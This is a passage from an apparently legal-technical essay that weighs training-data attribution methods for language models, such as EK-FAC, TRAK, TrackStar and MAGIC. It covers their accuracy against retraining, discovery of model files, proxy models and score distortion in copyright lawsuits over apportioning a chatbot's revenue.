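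The formula was therefore a fairly good estimate of something other than the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues named this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They compute it directly by adjusting the finished model to do worse on one example, while penalizing changes in its predictions on the training data and large changes to its parameters. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for this quantity.

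In one set of tests, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. For a simple network, the rank correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining from scratch was 0.01, so the scores did not predict the order of the true effects. The correlation was 0.35 with retraining from the finished parameters and 0.99 with the PBRF. But for LeNet, an older image network, the correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

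Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled data, which don't require an exact prediction of retraining. Apportionment demands more because a court wants to know what the developer would have had if it had never copied the novel, and a model trained without the novel could have learned some of the same things elsewhere. The PBRF instead describes a model that has learned from the novel and then partly forgets it. An expert who uses damped scores should say so and have separate evidence that they track the effects of retraining for a model like the defendant's.

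### Methods that use the finished model

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store. The main methods differ in how they avoid this problem.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the Hessian by ignoring interactions between layers and representing the curvature within each layer as a product of two much smaller tables. One table is computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while the two tables have about 17 million each. Another pass over the data corrects the amount of curvature in each direction.

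In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they computed scores for only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the training data. They also analyzed the models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into the assistant customers pay for. They tested their scores against the PBRF but did not examine how well the PBRF matches the effects of real training.

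Gradients also take up a lot of storage. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes, so gradients for a million documents would take 32 petabytes. Researchers therefore compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers with a projection, a fixed formula for combining its entries. A compressed gradient of 4,000 numbers takes 16 kilobytes.

TRAK combines this trick with a simplified version of the network, treating the output as a linear function of the parameters. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a standard statistical model for which good leave-one-out formulas exist. The compressed gradients serve as the input data for that model. Park and colleagues average the scores over several separately trained networks to reduce noise, but an expert who examines a commercial chatbot will usually have only one. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026)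 shows mathematically that if the compressed gradients are too short, TRAK may fail to distinguish influential examples from irrelevant ones.

LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, reduces the memory needed to compress gradients. Compressing the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers ordinarily requires a 128-terabyte projection table. LoGra compresses the numbers flowing into and out of each layer before it forms the gradient, so its tables take about one gigabyte. Choe and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a dataset of a billion tokens. It processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC.

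TrackStar also compresses gradients, and it estimates curvature from how gradient entries vary together in both the training data and the test questions. Fitting this estimate takes one pass over the training gradients (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). TrackStar then rescales every gradient to the same length, which changes what the score means.

An expert first computes a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much computation as one pass of training. Once she has saved compressed gradients to disk, she can score a new chatbot answer without going back to the training data. This makes the approach attractive for dividing revenue answer by answer.

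### Methods that follow the training run

A model's final parameters don't record the order in which it learned. SOURCE recovers some of this history by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each, which requires a few checkpoints instead of one.

MAGIC computes influence scores by working backward through every training step. Suppose a model's only parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number the model trains on. Training on 6 and then 10 moves the parameter to 3 and then to 6.5. The last step moved it by 3.5, so 10 gets a score of 3.5. The step before moved it by 3, but the last step halves any earlier difference, so 6 gets a score of 1.5. Both scores are correct, because the parameter would end at 3 without the 10 and at 5 without the 6. But the scores depend on the order of training, and the score for 10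 would have been 2.5 if the model had trained on it first. The scores also sum to only 5, while removing both numbers would lower the final parameter by 6.5.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) apply the same procedure to networks. They compute the influence function exactly, without separately approximating the Hessian, but they still assume that effects change in proportion to an example's weight. This assumption becomes less accurate as more data is removed. The software repeats the original training run, so it needs the same data in the same order, the same random choices and the same settings.

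MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each behavior the expert wants to explain. It is relatively fast for a single question about a small model. For one test image and a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one chip, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. A thousand questions would require a thousand replays of training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one replay can score any weighted combination of questions, so an expert who wants only the average loss over a thousand prompts needs one replay. For separate scores, their methods MAGE and SPELL estimate all the answers from fewer replays than there are questions. They have tested these methods on a language model with 92 million parameters.

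MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Standard training is often not smooth. One remedy is to start the analysis after the first few hundred training steps, but then the data used in those steps gets no score.

MAGIC also has trouble with long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained an 86-million-parameter language model from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As MAGIC worked backward through the training run, the numbers it tracked grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for the number formats that training software normally uses, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow but did not make the scores accurate. Running MAGIC over windows of 25 to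 100 steps worked much better, but each window covers only the data used in those steps.

MAGIC has worked on larger models only for fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom used it on Google's Gemma 2B, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, used it on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. These results would help a publisher whose novels the developer used for fine-tuning. They don't show that MAGIC could score novels used in the main training run, which is the more likely case.

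| Method | What it simplifies | Checkpoints needed | Main cost | Large published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | The Hessian | One | Passes over the data to estimate curvature, then a gradient for each example searched | 52 billion parameters, part of the training data |
| TRAK | The network | One, or several separately trained models | A gradient per example per model, stored in compressed form | 300 million parameters, fine-tuning |
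| LoGra | The gradients | One | A gradient per example, stored in compressed form | 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | The Hessian and the gradients | One | A gradient per example, stored in compressed form | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens |
| SOURCE | The training run | A few | A curvature estimate for each checkpoint | GPT-2, about 125 million parameters, fine-tuning |
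| MAGIC | Only the response to an example's weight | Enough to rebuild every step | Three to five training runs per question | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning with LoRA |

Quirke and colleagues advise researchers to use the method closest to a full replay that their computing budget allows. Opposing counsel can quote this advice to an expert who chose TrackStar because it needed less compute. The expert might answer that a replay was impossible. That would justify not using MAGIC, but it would not make TrackStar's scores more accurate.

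The methods also differ in which model they describe. MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have turned out on different training data with the same random choices. TRAK, when averaged over several networks, is closer to estimating how a newly trained model would turn out on average. The revenue came from the particular model, which favors MAGIC. But a developer that had never copied the novels would not have reproduced the same random choices, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that rankings of individual text blocks hardly carried over to runs with different random choices. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would address this but take several times as much computation.

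### Choices open to cross-examination

A correctly computed score can still mislead because of how the expert set up the problem. Most experts will measure the loss on some text, and that text always contains more than the feature in dispute. A passage in a novelist's style also has ordinary grammar, so the highest scores may go mostly to texts that taught the model grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the difference between the influence scores for two versions of a sentence that differ in a single respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". An expert for the publisher could do the same with a stylized passage and a plain paraphrase, but the developer would ask who wrote the paraphrase, since its wording affects the result.

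An expert could also try to measure something that customers value, such as story quality. Bergson, the software library that Quirke and colleagues describe, can trace behaviors for which there is no correct text. The user has the model produce several answers, a second language model grades them, and the software attributes the grades to training data. The developer would then object, with some justification, that the grades may not match the tastes of paying subscribers.

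The training loss in the formula also biases the scores. Examples that the model predicts badly have large gradients and tend to get large scores, while Deng and colleagues report that examples the model predicts confidently can look unimportant. This could hurt a publisher whose novel the model has memorized. If only that novel affects a certain parameter, then once the model fits the novel perfectly, the novel's gradient is zero, and so is its score. But without the novel, the parameter would have kept its starting value and the model could not reproduce the text. MAGIC is less exposed to this error because it includes the earlier training steps, when the loss was still high.

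Apportioning credit to a whole work requires combining the scores of its parts. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens, so a novel of 130,000 tokens would have about 250 scores. Adding them favors long works, while averaging them ignores length. Positive and negative scores within a group can also cancel out. In the arithmetic experiment, blocks of worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers trained the model further without any worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Part of this difference may be due to format, since the test problems were laid out like the worked examples. Still, an expert who relied on the summed scores would have testified that the worked examples contributed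 almost nothing.

Normalization can reverse a ranking. Suppose gradients have only two entries, the curvature is the same in every direction, and the test passage has the gradient (1, 0). Novel A has the gradient (4, 3) and novel B has (1, 0), so their unnormalized scores are 4 and 1. If the expert first rescales every gradient to length one, as TrackStar does, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1. Researchers rescale because a few examples with huge gradients can otherwise dominate every list. But a rescaled score measures the angle between two gradients, not a change in loss, so the expert can't present it as the estimated effect of removing a novel or treat a sum of such scores as a publisher's contribution.

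Unnormalized scores can have the wrong size as well. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them beside the true losses, because their order of magnitude was wrong. If every score is wrong by the same factor, each novel's share of the total is unaffected, but an expert could not use the scores to say how much worse the chatbot would have been without a given novel.

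The amount of damping, the length of the compressed gradients and the choice of checkpoint also affect the result, none of which the law prescribes. Deng and colleagues note that damping is hard to tune without knowing the true effects, and that too little can badly reduce accuracy. The developer's lawyer will ask how many settings the expert tried before choosing the ones in her report. She will have a better answer if she tuned them on works outside the lawsuit, wrote them down before scoring the publisher's novels, and reported how the scores change under other reasonable settings.

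## What an expert needs from the developer, and how scores can be distorted

An expert can choose her own settings, but she can't compute attribution scores without files that the developer controls. Developers of commercial models usually don't disclose the parameters or the architecture (the design of the model's layers). Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers. With answers alone, an expert can look for memorized passages but can't compute a gradient.

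| Material | Which methods need it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, as the model received it | All of them | Developer |
| Architecture and training settings | All except similarity search | Developer, which may publish part |
| Final weights | EK-FAC, LoGra, TrackStar | Developer |
| Checkpoints from during training | SOURCE, and MAGIC to avoid starting over | Developer, if it kept them |
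| Order of the data, random choices and optimizer state | MAGIC | Developer, if it kept them |
| Computing power | All, from one pass over the data to many training runs | Developer, or a cloud company for a fee |

Optimizer state is the set of running averages of past gradients that many training programs use to decide how far to move each parameter. Without it, an expert can't resume training from a checkpoint exactly as the developer would have.

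### Getting the files through discovery

Plaintiffs can request this material in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A protective order limits who may see it. For example, the *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from the authors' suits against OpenAI, has separate labels for confidential material, material for attorneys' eyes only, and source code.

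The best-documented inspection arrangement is from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), the authors' lawyers and experts could examine Anthropic's training data and code on an offline computer in a secure room, during business hours. They could not bring in phones or storage devices, or copy data into their notes. To get a copy of an excerpt, they had to save it in a special folder, and Anthropic then had five business days to produce it or object.

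Anthropic agreed to supply the programming language Python and four add-on packages, for tables, arithmetic, standard machine learning and text processing. An expert can use these to search for a title or count documents, but none of them computes the gradients of a large language model. The authors could ask for other software at their own expense. To compute influence scores, they would also have needed the model's weights, which the protocol doesn't mention, as well as suitable chips and an agreement on how to take the scores out of the room.

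Even searching can be slow. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs canceled a search for one of their works because it would take more than six hours, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of training data in AI litigation*. OpenAI had offered them only the documents of 20,000 words or more from a dataset it used to train GPT-4. In January 2025 the judge ordered it to produce the whole dataset under a security protocol, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The whole dataset matters for attribution because, although an expert might find most novels among the long documents, their influence also depends on what the model learned from everything else.

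Sterne Kessler suggests that developers offer an index of works or a list of hashes instead of the training data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and two identical files have the same hash. Comparing hashes could settle whether the training data includes an exact copy of a work, but nobody can compute an influence score from a hash.

Courts have also refused requests. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not make Meta produce its raw data, which was far larger than the datasets it used. This would hinder an attribution expert little, because she needs the data that went into training, not what the developer filtered out. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, according to the law firm McKool Smith, the court declined to make Midjourney, which runs an image generator, answer questions about its training process in more detail. That refusal could hinder an expert more, because she can't replay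 the training without knowing its settings.

In August 2026 the court in Disney's suit against Midjourney told Disney and its co-plaintiffs to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they had developed any consumer image or video generators featuring the works in the case, including "training datasets, datasources, or model weights" (*Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026)). The plaintiffs may be able to comply by producing documents that describe the weights rather than the weights themselves. No reported order appears to have given an opposing expert a commercial model's weights for attribution.

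Access can also go wrong after the parties agree on it. OpenAI gave news publishers two virtual machines for searching its training data, and in November 2024 its engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of them. The publishers had to redo weeks of work (eWeek, *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*), but they did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose (MediaPost, *AI Data Wipe*). In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its datasets. They say an employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

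Wang has ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of its models' outputs from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Logs like these could help an expert choose which behavior to score, because they are evidence of what people use the chatbot for.

### Public summaries of training data

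A plaintiff's case has to survive until discovery, which is hard if the developer keeps its datasets secret. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* (Morgante, 2025) connects this problem to an August 2025 ruling that dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim.

An expert can get some information from public records. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers synthetic data and the main sources, such as large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but does not require a list of works. A publisher might learn from a summary that the developer used a collection known to contain its novels, but not how many of them remained after filtering, how often the model trained on them, or when.

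Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue that a plaintiff with such a summary still can't trace how a work affected a model. They propose letting US courts use the summaries to check whether a developer's own records are complete. The US has no equivalent federal requirement, though members of Congress have proposed disclosure bills.

### Scores from a substitute model

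An expert who can't get the model's weights can train a substitute, or proxy, on the same data and compute scores on that. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three target models: a small image classifier, a music generator, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. Each had about 5,000 training examples, which in GPT-2's case were used to fine-tune a model that had already been through its main training.

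The researchers trained proxies of various designs and computed TRAK scores on them. They then retrained each target on 50 random subsets of its data and compared the results with the predictions from the proxy's scores. They measured the agreement with a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a useless one.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
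|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | Same design and size | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| | Same design, fewer channels per layer | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Music generator | Same design and size, 6 layers | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | Same design and size | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
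| | GPT-2 design, trained on simple stories | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should share the target's architecture family and that its size matters less. Their results mostly support this, with some exceptions. The nine-layer music model lost more than a third of the correlation, although it differs from the target only in its number of layers. ResNet-18, whose name places it in the target's family, lost more than two thirds. Training a proxy to imitate the target's answers hardly helped, so access to a chatbot's answers would not make up for a wrong guess about its architecture.

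In the GPT-2 test, DistilGPT2 did almost as well as a model of the target's own design, but even that model reached only 0.17. In a separate test, scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning. A developer's lawyer could ask what a score can show about a model's training if a model that never saw the data produces equally good scores. The expert could answer that a gradient measures how training on a text would change a model, so she can calculate it before the model trains on that text.

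The study assumes access to the full training data, which publishers often lack. Its largest target model is tiny by current standards. Because the LDS is based on retrained copies, it doesn't test whether the scores are right for the particular model that earned the revenue.

A proxy could satisfy Rule 702(b), which requires sufficient facts or data, if the expert got the training data and architecture in discovery and tested proxies of the same kind against retraining. Her scores would then measure the right thing imperfectly, as Neal's survey did in *Barry*. If she guessed the architecture, her opinion would depend on an unestablished premise, and a judge would have good reason to exclude it. Even a good proxy supports only a modest opinion, because a high LDS is evidence about the order of the effects, not their size.

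A developer would have more trouble defending a proxy, since it could have scored the chatbot itself. But if the developer trained small versions of the chatbot before the large one, the publisher should request those in discovery, because they would share much of the chatbot's design and nobody built them for the lawsuit.

### When one model learns from another

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. Suppose a developer trains model A on the 400 novels, has it write a million stories, removes any that closely copy a novel, and trains model B on the rest. Customers pay for B. The novels are not in B's training data, so an attribution method run on B can't score them and credits the synthetic stories instead. To measure what the novels contributed, an expert would have to retrain A without them, have it write a new set of stories, and retrain B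 on those. She would need the files for both models, which may belong to different companies.

Mukherjee and Chang call it "copyright laundering" when developers use chains of models to erase the connection to the original works. Their solution borrows from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine in criminal procedure, which excludes evidence that police found through an illegal search. A court would first have to rule that training model A infringed copyright and was not fair use. The plaintiff would then have to show that a second model, B, is "principally derived" from A, for example because B started from A's weights or because A wrote a material part of B's training data. The court would then presume that B is tainted.

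The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that B has an independent and lawful training history, or that retraining or verified unlearning has removed A's influence from B. Mukherjee and Chang would shift the burden to the developer because only the developer has the records. Similarly, patent law may require a manufacturer whose process is secret to prove that it did not use the patented process.

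Copyright law does not currently work this way, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. They cite law professor Mark Lemley's warning that a strict rule could penalize valuable products that don't themselves infringe. They reply that their presumption is rebuttable and applies only after a court has found infringement. Requiring that finding makes the proposal quite narrow for now. Their model case is *ROSS*, but ROSS's engine generated no text of its own that could be used to train a successor.

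Ordinary discovery can also recover some of the lost history. In *Kadrey*, according to Debevoise, the judge held that the authors were entitled to learn whether parts of copyrighted works had ended up in fine-tuning datasets that Meta made from other datasets. So tracing is not always as hopeless as Mukherjee and Chang suggest, at least when one company made both datasets and kept its records. A presumption of taint also would not determine how much the developer owes. Mukherjee and Chang leave that to section 504(b), so the developer could still try to prove that most of B's profit came from its engineers' work.

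### Distorted scores and how to prevent them

Researchers have found that whoever controls a model or contributes data to it can deliberately shift attribution scores. In a lawsuit about a finished model, the developer has more opportunity to do this, because a publisher can no longer change what the model trained on. But if a license or court order ties future royalties to scores, a publisher would profit from supplying text that scores well, whether or not it improves the model.

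Scores can mislead without any tampering. A developer might hand over the wrong version of the model or an incomplete dataset. Either side might also test hundreds of passages and report only the favorable results. Courts have allowed something similar with prompts. In *Tremblay*, the plaintiffs attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint, and OpenAI asked for every prompt they had tried, including unfavorable ones. The court protected the tests as the lawyers' work product (Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026)). In the Midjourney case, the studios also did not have to disclose prompts that produced nothing they used in their complaints. A testifying expert must disclose the data she considered, but lawyers can run tests without her and show her only the promising ones.

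The best protection is for both sides to agree on the test before anyone has seen a score. Courts already take this approach when they order samples of chatbot conversations. The protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* sets the size of two samples at five million rows each, using a formula from *Concord Music v. Anthropic*. A protocol for attribution could specify the model version, the test passages, the unit of attribution, the method and its settings. It could also specify how poorly the scores may match the results of retraining before the expert has to abandon them.

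The developer also has to preserve the files. In May 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even when users had asked for the deletion. The parties ended that continuing duty in October through the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). For attribution, the developer needs to keep the weights, checkpoints, training code, training data and a record of the data's order. Hashes of these files would let both experts confirm they are working from the same copies.

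Some data may be gone before a lawsuit begins. OpenAI deleted its copies of material from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and Wang later ordered it to turn over internal messages about the deletion (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). Mukherjee and Chang note that courts can impose sanctions on, or draw adverse inferences against, a developer that fails to preserve training records after it should have foreseen litigation.

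Finally, the other side's expert should be able to rerun the calculation on the same files and try other reasonable settings. She can also test the files by repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next. If her result is far from the second checkpoint, the data or settings she received are probably incomplete or wrong. If the developer objects to showing its weights to an opponent, the judge could appoint a neutral expert, as Mukherjee and Chang propose, to test the model under seal and report only the findings.

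## How accurate the scores are when tested against retraining

A second expert who reruns the calculation on the same files can confirm only the arithmetic. To test whether the scores predict what the chatbot would have been like without the novels, someone has to remove data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Researchers regularly do this with small models.

### The linear datamodeling score

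The most common test is the LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define it formally. In practice, a researcher:

1. draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time;
2. trains a new model on each subset, or several models whose results she averages, because chance affects training;
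3. measures the behavior of interest in the retrained models, such as the loss on a test passage;
4. adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, which gives the method's prediction for that subset;
5. ranks the subsets by prediction and by measured result, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

She repeats steps 3 to 5 for many test passages and averages the correlations. If d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and n is the number of subsets, the correlation is

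1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose a method predicts that five subsets will rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and they actually rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A high LDS is good evidence that a method detects real effects of training data, but much weaker evidence that it measures one publisher's share accurately. The LDS uses only ranks, so a method could have a perfect LDS and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much worse the chatbot would be without that publisher's work.

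The publisher's claim concerns a model trained on everything except its 400 novels, and the LDS also doesn't test that removal. A random half of the data contains about 200 of the novels, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10¹²⁰. Park and colleagues report that TRAK's scores remain predictive when nearly all the data stays in, which is some reassurance.

A mistake about a single work can easily go unnoticed. Suppose 10,000 documents have effects of equal size, half positive and half negative, and a method predicts every effect correctly except that it reverses the sign for one novel. The ordinary correlation between its predictions and the true effects would still be about 0.9998.

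Step 4 assumes that effects add up, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures how much that assumption can reduce accuracy. A model in the paper predicted retraining results directly from the list of examples in each subset, with a correlation of 0.738. When the researchers reduced it to one score per example and added the scores, the correlation fell to 0.386, because individual scores don't capture all the joint effects of the examples. Apportionment requires one number per work, so an expert can't avoid this loss by predicting the results for whole subsets more accurately.

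### Results on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, scored the training data for 50 test passages, and retrained the model 400 times.

| Method | LDS, with 95% confidence interval | Variation in results explained | Pairs of retrained models put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 96% | 93% |
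| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 19% | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 9% | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 4% | 57% |

The last two columns are rough conversions of the ordinary correlations that Quirke and colleagues report beside the LDS. The third column is the square of the correlation. The fourth relies on the assumption that predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, which Vary and colleagues found to be approximately true in their own experiments.

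An LDS of 0.257 means roughly that if someone used EK-FAC's scores to predict which of two retrained models had the higher loss on a passage, the prediction would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Nobody can convert this into a margin of error for one novel, because the test never isolates one novel. If the errors in individual scores are independent, some will cancel out when an expert adds up the scores for a whole catalog. Errors in the same direction, such as a bias against texts the model already predicts well, will not cancel.

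MAGIC's result is close to perfect partly because it keeps the random choices of one training run fixed, which removes variation due to chance. An expert is also less likely to be able to use MAGIC on a commercial chatbot than any of the other methods.

The results depend heavily on the settings. Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText and got an LDS of 0.464, almost twice the figure in the table. They averaged the attribution scores over ten separately trained models, which an expert can't do if the developer trained only one chatbot. They also compared the predictions with the average of five retrainings per subset. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used a larger WikiText dataset in *LoRIF* and got 0.394 for EK-FAC. For LoGra, they got 0.312 with 575 gigabytes of stored compressed gradients and 0.137 with 36 gigabytes. An expert therefore can't cite a published LDS for "EK-FAC"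 or "LoGra" as the accuracy of her own scores and has to test the version she ran.

### Removing the top-ranked data

Another test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and check whether its behavior changes more than when the same amount of data is removed at random. This test is closer to a lawsuit because both involve a specific group of examples.

Quirke and colleagues ran this test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is large for a retraining experiment. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped it answer questions about biosecurity. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The scores therefore identified data that affected the model's answers, at least for fine-tuning.

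Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a model for tables of data on 5,000 artificial tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 5% of tasks by influence score lowered accuracy by 0.013, while removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average. Removing the bottom 5% raised it slightly. When they ranked the tasks by similarity instead and removed the top 10%, accuracy didn't fall. This supports the distinction between resemblance and effect, although the model was not a language model.

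Removal tests provide little evidence about anything below the top of the list, and a publisher with one part in 100,000 of the training text may have no works among the top results. The tests also check the combined effect of the top group, so they can't show whether the method divided the credit correctly within it.

### Chance differences between training runs

Removing a tenth of the data can make a measurable difference, but removing one novel usually won't, because models trained on identical data already differ by chance. Vary and colleagues measured how much chance matters even when half the data changes. They trained 20 or 40 models on each subset and divided the variation due to chance by the variation due to the choice of data. The typical ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2.

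These ratios limit how well any method can do on the LDS. If the ratio is λ and the researcher averages R training runs per subset, perfect predictions would have an ordinary correlation of only

1/√(1 + λ/R)

with the results. With one run per subset, the limit is 0.48 for the image classifier and 0.85 for GPT-2. So chance explains much of the low scores on some image tasks, but not most of the gap between EK-FAC and a perfect method on GPT-2.

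The problem is much worse for a single work. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Suppose the loss on a passage varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing a novel raises the loss by 0.001 on average. To estimate that effect with a standard error of 0.0005, a researcher would need to train 800 models with the novel and 800 without it.

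Li and colleagues carried out a small version of this experiment. They took a GPT-2 task with 1,024 training examples, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated each removal with 50 different seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices), for about 2,500 retrainings in total. The correlation between the measured effects and their method's scores was about 0.40. Each example was about a thousandth of the data. The publisher's entire catalog is about a hundred-thousandth of the chatbot's data, so its effect would be harder to detect.

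Attribution scores for the same training data also vary with the random seed, as *f-INE* (2025) shows. In their experiment on tabular data, Bouadi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between influence scores from different runs. That ranking is fairly stable, but many individual examples would still change position.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* by treating each training run as a random draw from all the models that the same data could have produced. Attribution should predict how that distribution would shift if the developer removed a work. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method can predict the shift correctly and still correlate poorly with a handful of retrained models, because the shift is small compared with the variation between training runs. They also prove that, under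 certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this shift without requiring the loss to have a single lowest point.

The distribution of predictions across training runs can matter as well as the average. In one of the paper's examples, removing a data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. That point would have appeared unimportant under an ordinary score.

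An expert who takes this approach could testify that the average retrained model would have had a slightly higher loss, and could give a range. *f-INE* goes further by defining influence as how easily one could distinguish models trained with a piece of data from models trained without it, which turns attribution into a statistical test.

An expert usually has one commercial chatbot, and she can't estimate from a single trained model how much results vary between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a method could predict the average across runs perfectly and still be wrong about each run.

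The developer can also use this reply to argue that if it takes hundreds of training runs to detect a novel's effect, customers are unlikely to have noticed it. The publisher can answer that many small contributions add up to a product people pay for, so an effect too small to notice may still deserve a small payment.

### Finding documents that taught an invented fact

Because retraining is expensive and noisy, some researchers instead test attribution by teaching a model made-up facts, which can only have come from certain documents, and checking whether the method finds those documents.

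Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on two kinds of invented facts. Some documents described new functions that always return the same value. Others gave rules for sorting objects into queues, such as where to send a stalled vehicle. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each worded differently. They then asked the model questions and measured recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that appeared among the N highest-scoring documents.

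On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the sorting task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

BM25, a decades-old search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout. This reflects poorly on the gradient-based methods, but BM25 did well partly because each invented function in the test had a unique name, which made word matching easy. There would be no such name to match when tracing a novel's influence on a chatbot's prose style.

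Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way a document's score combines its tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct token, then

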